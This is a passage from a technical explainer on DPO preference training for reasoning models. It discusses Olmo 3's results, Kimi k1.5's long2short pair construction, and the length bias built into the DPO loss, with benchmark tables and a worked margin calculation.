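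Thirty-two attempts are too few to establish that. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 28% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 5%, that chance becomes 81%, so pass@32 rises sharply even though the model could already solve the problem. With 1,000 attempts, both versions would almost certainly succeed. The result does show that DPO helped with problems the SFT model rarely solved, and did not only make the model more consistent on moderately difficult ones.

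The source of the preference pairs may explain the difference from Gemma, which was trained only on its own solutions. Olmo's chosen answers came from a stronger model and could contain methods that Olmo seldom used. If this is right, the improvement in pass@k comes from the stronger model's answers as much as from the DPO loss.

### DPO without long reasoning

The team also trained Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without reasoning at length first. DPO made a much larger difference to this model's performance in mathematics.

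| Stage | 7B: MATH | 7B: AIME 2025 | 32B: MATH | 32B: AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 65.1 | 7.2 | 74.4 | 8.2 |
| DPO | 79.6 | 20.4 | 86.6 | 23.3 |
| RLVR | 87.3 | 32.5 | 93.4 | 57.9 |

Some of this gain may come from recovering ability the model already had. The SFT stage of Instruct started from the Think model, which had already scored 57.6% on AIME 2025 at 7B, and taught it to give short answers. Larger models also tend to write longer answers, so preference pairs chosen by model size encourage length, which helps in mathematics.

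Most of the improvement in mathematics came from using preference pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B. A development model scored 65.5% on MATH before DPO and 72.2% after training on pairs that GPT-4.1 had selected from the answers of several strong models. Across nine tests, however, this dataset was no better than the one for the previous Olmo generation, and the team suspected that the chosen and rejected answers were both too good. To widen the gap between them, the team added answers from weak models and always rejected the worst one. This raised the nine-test average from 55.4% to 57.4%, but MATH only from 72.2% to 72.6%. Training on the Qwen3 pairs instead gave 79.1% on MATH, and combining both kinds of pairs gave 80.0%.

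In a fifth of the Qwen3 pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, and DPO made the model wordy, which was a drawback in everyday use. The team therefore dropped chat pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This lowered the scores on MATH and AIME after DPO, but the model ended up better after RLVR, and training was steadier. They suggest that, at 7B, a concise model makes better use of RLVR's limit of 8,000 tokens per answer.

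### Shortening long reasoning

DPO can also shorten answers directly. In *Kimi k1.5*, Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Moonshot AI used it to turn a model that reasons at length into one that needs fewer tokens. They call this kind of training "long2short".

The long-reasoning model writes several solutions to each problem, and the shortest correct one becomes the chosen solution. The rejected solutions are of two kinds: wrong ones that are longer than the chosen one, and correct ones at least 1.5 times as long. Suppose the model writes five solutions:

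| Solution | Length in tokens | Correct? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | No | None, because it is shorter than B |
| B | 1,000 | Yes | Chosen |
| C | 1,300 | Yes | None, because it is only 1.3 times as long as B |
| D | 1,800 | Yes | Rejected |
| E | 2,500 | No | Rejected |

If an answer checker labelled solutions by correctness alone, B and D would never form a pair. Pairs like this let the developers use problems that the model always solves, which would otherwise drop out and on which long reasoning is most wasteful. But the wrong solution A is never rejected. Every pair favours the shorter solution, so nothing in the data discourages the model from stopping too early and guessing.

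In long-reasoning models, shorter solutions tend to be correct more often. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that two models' wrong answers on MATH averaged more than 6,000 tokens, while their correct answers averaged fewer than 3,000. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered each question several times. Always choosing the shortest response gave an accuracy of 66.7%, compared with 36.7% for the longest.

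Much of this correlation comes from difficulty, since hard problems lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Comparing solutions to the same problem controls for difficulty within each pair, but a model can still learn to prefer shorter solutions in general, even on problems that need long reasoning. *OpenThoughts* also notes that the shortest response is not always the best choice.

The DPO loss has a further difficulty with such pairs, because implicit rewards add up over tokens. If training changes the log-probability of every token in both solutions by the same small amount $\delta$, the margin changes by

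$$\beta\,\delta\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big).$$

When the chosen solution is the shorter one, the bracket is negative, and making all tokens less probable widens the margin. With 1,000 tokens in the chosen solution, 3,000 in the rejected one and $\beta = 0.1$, lowering every token's log-probability by 0.005 gives a margin of 1, even though the model has not learned to tell the two solutions apart. It also makes the chosen solution about 150 times less probable. Pairs with a large difference in length therefore make more likely the fall in probability that DPO-Positive and similar losses are designed to prevent.

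When the chosen answer is longer, the same sum rewards making all tokens more probable. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues that DPO therefore gives too much weight to long chosen answers and too little to short, sound ones, which makes models verbose.

Kimi Team compared its methods for shortening reasoning by plotting accuracy against the average number of tokens. Reinforcement learning that favoured short answers gave the best accuracy for the tokens used, and the resulting model solved 60.8% of AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens. DPO also shortened the reasoning, but it was less accurate for the tokens it used. The team shows the DPO result only as a point on the plot, so the size of the gap is hard to judge.

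Shorter reasoning lowered accuracy even with the better method. The full k1.5 model scored 77.5% on AIME 2024 and 96.2% on MATH-500, while the best results for short reasoning were 60.8% and 94.6%. The extra tokens were evidently necessary for many AIME problems but not for most MATH-500 problems.

### Preference training in open models since Olmo 3

When Olmo 3 appeared, most open projects for reasoning models had left out preference training. Olmo Team and colleagues attribute this to a common view that preference training serves to match human tastes rather than to improve ability. The OpenThoughts3 and s1 models used only SFT. SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, had SFT and a preference stage but no reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 was unusual in combining SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning.

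Teaching material from 2026 still includes the preference stage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide from November, lists the training stages in order as pretraining, SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning, but its experiments start from models that already follow instructions and focus on reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites automatic answer checking as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models.

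Two model reports from 2026 also focus on reinforcement learning. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) presents SFT as the stage that teaches individual reasoning skills, which reinforcement learning later combines. Successful solutions from early reinforcement learning runs also go into the SFT data.

*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a model trained without a preference stage. Its developers applied RLVR to Apriel-1.5, a 15-billion-parameter model trained on worked reasoning without any preference training or reinforcement learning. They rejected a newer version because it had already been through reinforcement learning, and popular models such as Qwen3 because their training data is described only in general terms. They also note that their method relies on problem difficulty and answer length, and that using it with DPO would require building pairs or weights from those signals.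 Kimi k1.5's developers used length, but not difficulty, when building their pairs.

These reports are too few to show what most developers of open models now do. Apriel-Reasoner's starting point also suited an experiment on reinforcement learning, so choosing it is not evidence that a preference stage would have made the model worse.
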